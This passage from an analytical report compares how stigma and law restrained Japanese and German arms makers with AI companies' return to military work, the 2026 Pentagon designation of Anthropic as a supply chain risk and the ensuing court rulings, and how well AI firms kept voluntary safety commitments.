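### What carries over to AI companies

Like Mitsubishi Electric, Google and Microsoft have huge civilian businesses to protect, and a single military contract may add very little to their revenue, as Project Maven did for Google. Japan's experience suggests that reputation can restrain such a company, at least while the contract stays small. It gives less reason to expect that reputation would restrain a company whose main product is the dangerous one. OpenAI and Anthropic can turn down a particular customer to protect the rest of their sales, but neither has a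 larger, safer business to protect by holding back its newest model.

Japan's export ban also applied to every Japanese company, so if Mitsubishi Heavy Industries did not export a missile, no Japanese competitor could take the order, although a foreign one could. AI companies have no such protection, as Anthropic found when OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. A company that holds back only to protect its reputation may lose the business to a rival.

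The stigma against Japan's arms makers also drew on the memory of a war that had killed people's relatives and burned their cities. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and ChatGPT remains very popular. Critics would struggle to stigmatize the whole industry, but they might succeed with particular uses, such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

The ban was easier to remove than its long life suggested. It was a government policy on how to apply Japan's trade law, so Abe's cabinet could replace it in 2014 and Takaichi's could lift most of the remaining limits in 2026. Parliament now learns of a lethal export only after the National Security Council has approved it. A formal rule on AI would be just as vulnerable if ministers could rewrite it on their own, especially when a foreign threat made the restricted technology look necessary.

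## Germany's arms makers: how quickly a stigma faded after 2022

Like Japanese arms makers, German ones had had a bad reputation for decades, but some bankers began to court them openly within about a week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Japanese arms makers were still avoiding publicity months after their government decided to rearm. Unlike Japan, Germany had no general ban on arms exports, so its experience is a better test of what public disapproval can do without one.

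### Before the invasion

Germany has what Chatham House's *Will Germany rearm quickly enough?* (2025) calls a "pacifist and demilitarized legacy" from the years after the Second World War. Arms makers then became even less popular because of their own conduct. Küntzler's *Regard critique sur la nouvelle image de l'industrie militaire en Allemagne* (2025) mentions corruption cases and sales to conflict zones. Heckler & Koch, for example, illegally exported guns to parts of Mexico, where security forces used them against protesters. Peace activists used to demonstrate in Oberndorf, where the company has a large factory.

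Dozens of German universities adopted civil clauses, which commit their researchers to peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen did so in 1986. Arms makers could still do their own research, but they lost potential partners.

The growth of sustainable investing also gave banks and funds a reason to avoid arms makers. In 2021 Hans Christoph Atzpodien, who runs Germany's largest arms lobby, complained that fund managers were grouping his industry with alcohol, gambling and child labor. Many investors refused to buy shares in any company that earned even a single-digit percentage of its revenue from defense, according to BondGuide's *Green Sustainable Finance 2022* (2022). Unlike oil companies, arms makers could not appeal to funds that bought the cleanest firms in each industry.

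In January 2022 Armin Papperger, chief executive of Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, told local media that two public-sector banks, LBBW and BayernLB, had cut off its credit over ESG concerns. Bloomberg News' *Banks Change Course on Weapons Finance as Defense Spending Soars* (2022) reported that a European lobby group knew of similar cases across the EU. According to *German banks and the war*, a case study by ExitArms, whose campaigners track arms deliveries to countries at war, LBBW's policy at the time accepted weapons meant for EU or NATO countries, but Rheinmetall also had customers elsewhere.

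### What the disapproval cost

Ordinary loans play only a small part in the arms business, so losing a lender hurts an arms maker less than one might expect. Michael Kotzbauer, deputy chief executive of Commerzbank, told Maier (2026), in *Defence*, that a government ordering weapons usually pays a deposit and wants a bank to guarantee that money in case the company fails to deliver. Companies often need similar guarantees to import parts or export finished products, he said.

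When some banks refuse to provide guarantees, the others can charge more. Suppose a company needs a guarantee for a €200 million deposit and pays 1% a year for it instead of 0.8%. The extra cost is €400,000 a year, which is unlikely to stop a €1 billion order from going ahead. The company would be in serious trouble only if every bank refused, which never happened. Kotzbauer said that Commerzbank had supported lending to defense companies even when this attracted criticism. He had an interest in saying so, but the bank's chief executive at the time of the invasion also described arms makers as existing clients.

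Selling shares was probably more expensive. A broker's note on Research Tree, a website that collects investment research, forecast profits for 2022 to 2024 and set a target price of €110 for Rheinmetall's shares, which implied a 25% "ESG discount" for defense. At a 25% discount, a company has to issue a third more shares to raise the same sum. The broker thought the discount was unlikely to disappear.

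There is little sign that any of this reduced exports. In 2021 the German government approved about €9.4 billion of arms exports, a record at the time. Küntzler lists Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Algeria and India among the industry's customers, although German policy treats sales outside the EU and NATO as exceptions. Exports might have been higher without the stigma, but the buyers were foreign governments, which had no reason to care whether German fund managers approved of their suppliers.

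Bank policies also had a large gap. ExitArms points out that banks often refuse to finance particular activities but still lend to the companies involved in them, usually for general business purposes. A company that makes both civilian goods and weapons can borrow for the civilian goods and spend the money on weapons.

Disapproval probably had more effect on production at home, through politics. For decades, German governments were reluctant to spend on the military, so the industry's most important customer bought less than it might have.

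In 2011 Rheinmetall won a contract to build a combat training center in Russia. The German government halted the work in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and Rheinmetall demanded €130 million in damages from the German state. The company was still pursuing the case after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, while presenting itself as a defender of European democracy. Papperger said he had to protect the shareholders' interests.

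### The first week, and the years after it

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Three days later, Chancellor Olaf Scholz promised a special fund of €100 billion for the German armed forces and called the moment a *Zeitenwende*, or turning point. German arms makers' shares rose steeply.

By the following Thursday, the Swedish bank SEB had announced it would reverse its ban on investing in weapons. Commerzbank's chief executive, Manfred Knof, had told analysts there would be more investment in the German defense industry, "and they're all our clients". Bloomberg News noted that arms makers had been near-pariahs only two months earlier.

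It is tempting to conclude that lenders dropped a norm held for decades in about a week. But the lenders' policies were much younger than the norm, and most of them took longer than a week to change:

| Institution | Policy before the invasion | Change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEB | No investment in defense, under a policy about a year old | Allowed it in some funds | Within about a week |
| Commerzbank | Already financed arms makers | Welcomed more business, then wrote support for German and allied forces into its policy | Within about a week, then June 2022 |
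| LBBW | Only weapons for EU and NATO countries | Accepted any export with a German license, except to fragile states or serious human rights abusers | Mid-2022 |
| BayernLB, DZ Bank, UniCredit | Various limits | None announced by about early 2023 | |
| BVI, the German fund association | Sustainable funds could not hold companies with more than 10% of revenue from arms | Excluded only makers of weapons that international law forbids | December 2024 |

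Only the political aversion to military spending was really decades old, and Scholz abandoned it within three days of the invasion. Among the lenders, SEB dropped a rule it had only just adopted, and Commerzbank announced more of what it was already doing. DZ Bank and UniCredit may have changed nothing because they had little to relax, as their arms policies had already been independently rated "very weak". Commerzbank's *Auf dem Vormarsch* (2025) describes arms as an unloved child of the finance industry until February 2024, two years after the invasion, though that date could be a slip for 2022.

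Still, bankers' public statements matter to a company looking for money. An arms maker's finance director who had expected a refusal in January 2022 could have expected at least a meeting in March.

### From outcast to football sponsor

Over the next two years Rheinmetall became far more visible. Papperger opened its factories to the media for the first time in 2023, and that March the company joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 40 largest listed companies. In February 2024 Scholz attended the groundbreaking ceremony for a new Rheinmetall ammunition plant and told the workers they could be proud of their work there.

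In May 2024, days before playing in the Champions League final, the football club Borussia Dortmund announced a three-year sponsorship by the arms maker Rheinmetall. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, defended the deal, even though his party, the Greens, grew out of the peace movement. He said Germany could no longer ignore the arms industry, adding, "We are in a different, more threatening world," according to Reuters' *Armsmaker's sponsorship of soccer club BVB shows new reality, says German minister*.

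Public opinion moved in the same direction, but not as far. Sturm's *Most Germans say defence industry investments justifiable* reported a May 2025 poll of 1,012 people. Just over 56% thought private investment in the arms industry was justifiable, while about 44% thought it more or less reprehensible. Shortly before the invasion, 53% had reservations in a survey by the same company. If the two questions were comparable, disapproval fell by only about nine percentage points. Men were much more likely than women to approve, and most women still did not.

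A modest change in opinion can produce a sudden change in behavior, because a foreign threat both raises what a company can earn from arms makers and reduces what it expects to lose from people who object. Suppose a bank could earn €10 million a year from arms makers but expects to lose €15 million from customers who object, so it refuses the business. Then a war raises the possible earnings by 30%, to €13 million, and reduces the expected loss by 20%, to €12 million. The bank now accepts the business, though neither change alone would have been enough. In the deterrence condition, the threat both raised *S* and lowered *L*.

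### What the share price measured

By February 2025 Rheinmetall's share price was about ten times its level at the start of the war. In May 2026 the peace researcher Herbert Wulf put the gain since 2022 at more than 1,000% (Wulf, 2026, in *Greenwashing European Weapons Production*).

Very little of that rise can have come from the fading of the stigma. If the whole company had been trading at a 25% discount, ending it would have raised the share price by a third. The price would still have had to multiply by 7.5 to reach ten times its starting value. The obvious explanation is orders, as Germany planned to spend €108.2 billion on defense in 2026, up from €86 billion in 2025.

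Recent events support that explanation. Rheinmetall's shares have fallen by nearly 50% since early January 2026, according to Morningstar's *Arms Maker Rheinmetall Slashes Midterm Forecasts After Order Setbacks* (2026). The government canceled a large frigate order and delayed a combat vehicle project, but Germans did not start to disapprove of the company again. Euronews' *Rheinmetall shares plunge 17% after profit warning over order delays* (2026) reported that the shares dropped by more than 17% in early trading on November 5 after a warning about delays to contracts and ammunition approvals. That is about ten times the average fall that Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found after press reports of pollution.

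On November 27 Rheinmetall cut its sales target for 2030 from about €50 billion to between €33 billion and €37 billion. Even so, it expects sales to grow by a third in 2026, to about €13.2 billion, and its operating profit rose by 62% in the third quarter (trend.at's *Rheinmetall senkt Prognose für 2026 erneut* (2026)).

### What remains of the stigma

Dortmund's supporters never accepted the sponsorship. More than 90 fan clubs and supporter groups backed protests around the first home league match of the 2024 season. In November 2024, the club's members voted 556 to 247, with 52 abstentions, in favor of ending the deal (Gallagher, 2026, *Dortmund will not renew controversial Rheinmetall sponsorship*). The vote did not bind the managers, but on November 13, 2026, the club and Rheinmetall announced that they would let the contract expire on June 30, 2027. LAOLA1's *Aus für umstrittenen Sponsoring-Deal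 bei Borussia Dortmund* (2026) called the fans' criticism decisive.

Giving up the sponsorship will cost Dortmund high single-digit millions of euros a year, unless another sponsor pays as much. Its chief executive, Carsten Cramer, personally favored working with Rheinmetall but feared dividing the club (Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Cramer* (2026)). More than four years after the invasion, reputational pressure therefore still worked on a manager who disagreed with the critics.

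However, Dortmund will honor the whole contract, and Rheinmetall will lose some advertising but no orders. The vote is also weak evidence of German opinion in general, because only 855 people took part and someone can think Germany needs tanks without wanting a football club to advertise the company that makes them.

Some limits on investment also survive. Sustainable funds in Germany still cannot invest in makers of weapons that international law forbids, such as cluster munitions. When LBBW loosened its general policy in 2022, it lowered the share of revenue that companies could earn from biological or chemical weapons from 5% to zero. Many universities have kept their civil clauses, but Bavaria banned such clauses in 2024.

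Critics argue that the industry's new image is largely a product of public relations. Küntzler describes how arms makers and their lobbyists present themselves as protectors of democracy, sustainable businesses, job creators and companies that obey the government's export policy. Politicians repeat many of these arguments. When criticised for exports to conflict zones, Papperger has said that Rheinmetall does what the government allows and that critics should complain to the government. But Rheinmetall also helped an Indian company set up an ammunition factory that will be able to operate without German approval because of gaps in Germany's rules on exporting know-how.

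Public relations cannot explain the timing, though. In October 2021 the European arms makers' association was already arguing that defense makes peace, and therefore sustainability, possible, but few investors seem to have been persuaded until Russia invaded Ukraine four months later.

The campaign may explain why the arms industry came to be treated as sustainable, not just acceptable. Christian Klein, a professor of sustainable finance, told DW in March 2022 that it was "absurd to say weapons are sustainable". He also pointed out that a business, such as hairdressing, can fail to qualify as sustainable without being harmful. Funds could therefore have accepted arms makers while keeping them out of products sold as sustainable. However, Wulf cites an estimate that sustainable-labelled investments in arms would pass €50 billion in 2025.

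### Changed facts or failed restraint?

Germans who changed their minds can say that the facts had changed. Before 2022, the public mostly heard about German weapons in connection with corruption or foreign wars such as the one in Yemen. After the invasion, the same factories were supplying a democracy under attack and an army that might have to defend Germany. Disapproving of weapons regardless of who uses them, and for what, would be a prejudice. Even ExitArms, which opposes looser bank rules, describes the deliveries to Ukraine as the only ones in its database that support a country's right to defend itself against a war of aggression. Banks and funds also continued to exclude outlawed weapons, and LBBW tightened its rule, which suggests that they still cared which weapons they financed.

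The opposing view is that restraint gave way when Germany most needed it. War raises the demand for weapons, the profit from selling them and the temptation to overlook where they end up, so scrutiny is more valuable than in peacetime. ExitArms worried that the case for helping Ukraine would be used to justify arms sales of every kind. The best evidence for this concern is LBBW's new policy. Supplying Ukraine required only an exception for Ukraine, but LBBW agreed to finance almost any arms export that the German government licensed. The government has previously approved sales to Egypt, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, all of which critics accuse of serious human rights abuses. In November 2023 Boris Pistorius, the defense minister, said he wanted to support arms deals with countries such as India and Indonesia, while conceding that the buyers were not always flawless democracies.

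Each view fits part of what happened. The war gave banks a good reason to finance shells for Ukraine and tanks for the German army, but a poor one to finance sales to governments uninvolved in the war or to call artillery a sustainable investment. Because the stigma had covered the whole industry, its weakening also helped sales that the war did not justify.

Whether the public was right or wrong to change its mind, the arms makers' critics could not have relied on its disapproval during a crisis. That matters for anyone hoping that stigma will restrain AI companies. The formal rules were not entirely dependable either, since Scholz's government promised a new law on arms exports and never passed it. But an arms maker still needed a license to export a weapon in March 2022, just as it had in January.

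## How AI companies returned to military work

Japanese and German companies became more willing to deal in weapons as foreign threats grew. America's leading AI companies relaxed their own policies on military work between January 2024 and February 2025, although nobody had attacked the United States. A year later, the American government punished one of them, Anthropic, for refusing two military uses of its AI. Military work had once seemed a risk to a company's reputation, but refusing it could now bring government punishment.

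### Three policies rewritten

| Company | Old policy | New policy | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No use for "military and warfare" or weapons development | No use to harm people or to "develop or use weapons" | Clearer rules, and room for beneficial security work |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of its Llama models for "military, warfare" or espionage | The same, with an exception for American security agencies and their contractors | American open models should beat China's |
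| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights | Democracies should lead in AI |

OpenAI did not announce the change to its ban on military work, but The Intercept noticed it within days. The company said the old ban had seemed to rule out work it approved of, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with a Pentagon research agency. It did not mention China. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to help the arms maker Anduril improve its defenses against hostile drones, and Altman said the company supported American-led efforts to make AI uphold democratic values.

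Meta kept its ban on military use but exempted American security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, argued that the democratic world would benefit if American open models succeeded over Chinese ones. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an old version of Llama for military use. Meta objected that this broke its rules, but it could not take back a model that people had already downloaded, so the ban depended on users choosing to obey it.

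Google's change went furthest, because it deleted the entire list of technologies it had promised in 2018 not to pursue. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for leadership in AI. The old pledge was vague in places, but critics could check a weapons contract against it. It is much harder to show that Google has broken its new promise of "appropriate" oversight.

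### From pilot projects to "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's rules let military customers use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, among other uses.

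These rules caused no recorded trouble until the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum that included the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

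Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not give way by the afternoon of February 27, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

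### What the designation does

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. Congress created the first such power in 2010 because it feared attacks through imported technology. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation that followed on March 3 was narrower and covered only work for the Pentagon.

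Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He argued that an AI model is a black box whose maker could tamper with it, and that Anthropic had become untrustworthy by insisting on limits stricter than the law and by "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". His best argument concerned command, because no army would want to call a supplier for permission during an attack. He later said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.

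Rita Lin, the judge in California, found little evidence that Claude posed any danger. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael even emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

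### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under a law known as section 3252 | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
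| Early ruling | March 26: blocked them | April 8: left it in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position since | Permanently blocked | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, did not apply to Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats the central distinction in the ruling as one between rejecting Anthropic's terms, which the government could do, and using unrelated powers to punish the company for offering them, which it could not.

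The Washington court had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. But it considered this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and weighed it against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

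The September ruling depended largely on the word "manipulate", which appears in the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read the word as implying no bad motive and considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

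CCIA, a technology industry association, supported Anthropic in court, so its alarm about the ruling is unsurprising. Still, Henderson's point is serious for any company that wants to set conditions. Anthropic did not behave like a saboteur, since it had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. He noted that the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

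For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and its contractors cannot use Claude for Pentagon work. MeriTalk reported in April that contractors could still use Claude for other customers and that Anthropic could still work with other government agencies. The later rulings did not change this.

Agencies have not treated Anthropic consistently. Several cut it off within hours of Trump's order, and the State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Yet in April the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using the company's new Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited. But the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of the department's classified AI workload had already left Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

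### The price of saying no

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon agreement. Most of the threatened loss came from other customers, because a contractor that feared losing its military business had a reason to drop Claude everywhere. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

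Public approval would probably not have made up for that. The organizers of the ChatGPT boycott estimated that they had caused a little over 200,000 cancellations. If all those people had subscribed to Claude at $20 a month, Anthropic would have gained about $48 million a year. It would have needed more than 8 million new subscribers to replace $2 billion. The gap is very wide, although the comparison leaves out people who switched independently of the campaign and the value of a good reputation in hiring researchers and selling to other businesses.

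The threat of retaliation can therefore lead a company to accept military work that it would otherwise refuse for reputational reasons. Suppose a company expects to gain $500 million in goodwill by refusing a military use and to lose a contract that would earn it $100 million, so it refuses. If there is also a 20% chance that the government will retaliate and cost it $3 billion, the expected cost of refusing rises from $100 million to $700 million, and the company signs.

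Anthropic refused anyway, and most of the feared loss did not occur. The government pointed out in court that the company's valuation had risen. Lin replied that this reflected her order of March 26, which had restored the earlier situation. Anthropic's survival is therefore partly evidence of the value of a formal rule, since a court applying the Constitution stopped Hegseth's ban on contractors after the company's popularity had failed to do so.

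Anthropic also had many respectable supporters. The appeals court's docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former military secretaries and retired officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists one brief supporting the Pentagon, from a fellow at a think tank allied with Trump. Two of the three judges sided with the Pentagon.

The designation's role in frightening other companies is harder to judge. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Trump's order, but negotiations must have begun earlier, and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Google signed its classified agreement in April, after its managers had seen what happened to Anthropic, but it had already abandoned its pledge on weapons and may well have signed without the threat.

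### The limits that companies keep

Google's 2026 agreement permits any lawful use of Gemini, although The Information reported that the contract describes Gemini as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Anthropic had insisted on restrictions on nearly the same two uses. However, the contract reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, so Google has little power to enforce the stated intention.

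In May the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, for lawful use of their technology on classified networks. With so many suppliers available, no single company can expect to stop a project by withdrawing.

Anthropic's contract set firmer limits, but the company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. It would have depended on officials to honor the contract or on someone to leak a breach. A presidential memo in June 2026 further weakened suppliers' position. Constantin reports that, under the memo, they need the government's approval to disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on.

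European companies that set their own limits on military use would have little more protection. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a European developer that refused a military use would also have to rely on its contract. Constantin adds that such a developer would not face a designation like Anthropic's.

### Did geopolitics remove the stigma?

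Meta and Google both cited competition between democracies and their rivals, and Amodei opened his February statement by stressing the need to use AI to defend democracies. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also shown how effective cheap drones and good software could be. Geopolitics surely made military work easier to justify to employees and the public.

The timing fits less well with the explanation that foreign threats led companies back to military work. In July 2017, almost a year before Google gave up Project Maven, China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. OpenAI kept its military ban for nearly two years after Russia invaded Ukraine, then dropped it without mentioning either country. A foreign threat can take time to change people's minds, but companies also have a reason to prefer a patriotic explanation to a commercial one.

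Money explains some of the changes better than others. Meta charged nothing for Llama, so it had no direct revenue to gain from its exception, although it had an interest in persuading Washington that open models served America. $200 million is less than 0.1% of Google's annual revenue. Google could earn more from cloud computing, where the Pentagon had created a program in 2022 worth up to $9 billion, shared among Google and three competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were much smaller and had more to gain from government customers and their contractors.

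OpenAI and Meta changed their policies while Joe Biden was president, so the change of administration cannot explain those first two changes. Google changed its policy two weeks after Trump's inauguration, which may be a coincidence. Trump's government had far more influence on what happened next. Under the earlier arrangements, Anthropic could keep its two limits and still win security clearances and contracts. Hegseth's memorandum ruled out such limits, and the designation made it dangerous for a company to keep them.

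Employees had also lost influence, perhaps partly because of layoffs. Google laid off about 12,000 people in January 2023, before any of the three policies changed. A softer job market helps explain why companies could ignore objections, but not why they wanted military work. This explanation also fits elite AI researchers poorly, because their pay was rising fast.

Investors in defense start-ups may have supplied some of that motive. The prominent Silicon Valley venture capital firms Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz both backed Anduril and OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board. Anduril's valuation more than doubled to about $30 billion between August 2024 and June 2025. This growth made arms look like a respectable and profitable business to people AI executives knew well. But no published evidence shows that these investors asked for a policy change, and Google, which went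 furthest, did not depend on them for money.

The 2026 protests by Google employees and ChatGPT users suggest that military work still carries a stigma, contrary to the claim that geopolitics removed it. Disapproval seems to have weakened less than companies' willingness to act on it. Foreign threats probably helped companies justify returning to military work, but competition for customers and government pressure explain more of why they gave up specific limits.

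### The case for working with the military

Many people in the industry would deny that a weaker stigma is a loss for safety. Democracies need armed forces, and those forces will use AI whether or not the most careful developers supply it. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors after Google left. On this view, a company that understands its model's weaknesses does more good by explaining them to officers and refusing a few dangerous uses than by avoiding military work.

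Anthropic's record before 2026 supports this argument. Amodei told Michael that he based his proposed limits on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, not on "second-guessing" the military's expertise. He judged Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare but suitable for many other tasks. The Pentagon accepted both the technology and the limits for about two years, and Anthropic heard only praise for Claude's performance. A stigma against all military work would have prevented the useful applications along with the dangerous ones.

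The government's supporters go further and would leave the safeguards to the state. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". A Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD said in February the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and few people would want every supplier to have a say in how a war is fought.

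But if the Pentagon did not want those uses, it would have given up little by signing a contract that ruled them out. And if the law has not caught up with AI, as Amodei argued, "any lawful use" offers less protection than it seems to. The argument for careful participation also depends on the customer accepting the supplier's limits, and in 2026 the Pentagon replaced the supplier that insisted on enforceable limits with others that asked for less. Anthropic could refuse to take part in the two uses, but only a law against them would bind the Pentagon no matter which company it hired.

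## Voluntary promises and binding rules compared

When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, the company could cite a contract. Most safety promises by AI companies are not in any contract, so they test how well reputation alone can enforce a promise.

### What companies did after promising the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They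 agreed on about three-quarters of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies seem to have been better at keeping the promises that customers would notice. All 16 published accounts of what their models could do, which also served as advertising. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

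Some of the low scores may reflect secrecy, since companies have good reason not to publish details of their security and the researchers gave credit only for published evidence. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-made images and sound, partly because those without models that generate images or sound passed automatically. The scores can't show whether a company would have taken the same steps without promising anything.

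### Promises to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework a year and a half later.

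*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. Nuclear power is a tough standard for such a young industry, but a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so most companies could promise far more than they do.

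Many of the frameworks are also hard to break because they leave companies so much discretion. Companies often say they "may consider" a pause, and they usually leave the final decision to their executives. In 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in its framework and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released, so a careless release by one company can lower the standard for another.

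Vague promises weaken reputation as a deterrent because critics cannot easily show that a company has broken one. Auditors have the same difficulty. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests turning each commitment into specific controls, because the original wording leaves reviewers too much room for interpretation.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

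Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

The policy seems to have changed Anthropic's behavior. To comply, the company built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version. Much of this account comes from Anthropic, but it is some of the better evidence that a voluntary promise can produce a real precaution.

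On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer committed it to pausing on its own. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly when a model had become too dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer laboratory trials had not shown that the risk was high.
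- It had hoped that its warnings would prompt governments to act, and the American government had moved slowly.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at the highest levels. The research organization RAND had described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

An executive gave TIME a more commercial reason, which is another example of the collective action problem. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

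The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will publish safety goals, grade its own progress towards them and report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Outsiders will therefore learn more about these risks than before, but Anthropic has no standing commitment to stop when it finds one.

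Anthropic's old promise to pause dangerous AI development was weaker than its reputation suggested. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training. Stelling and colleagues found a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Anthropic's own executives decided whether a model had crossed the relevant threshold.

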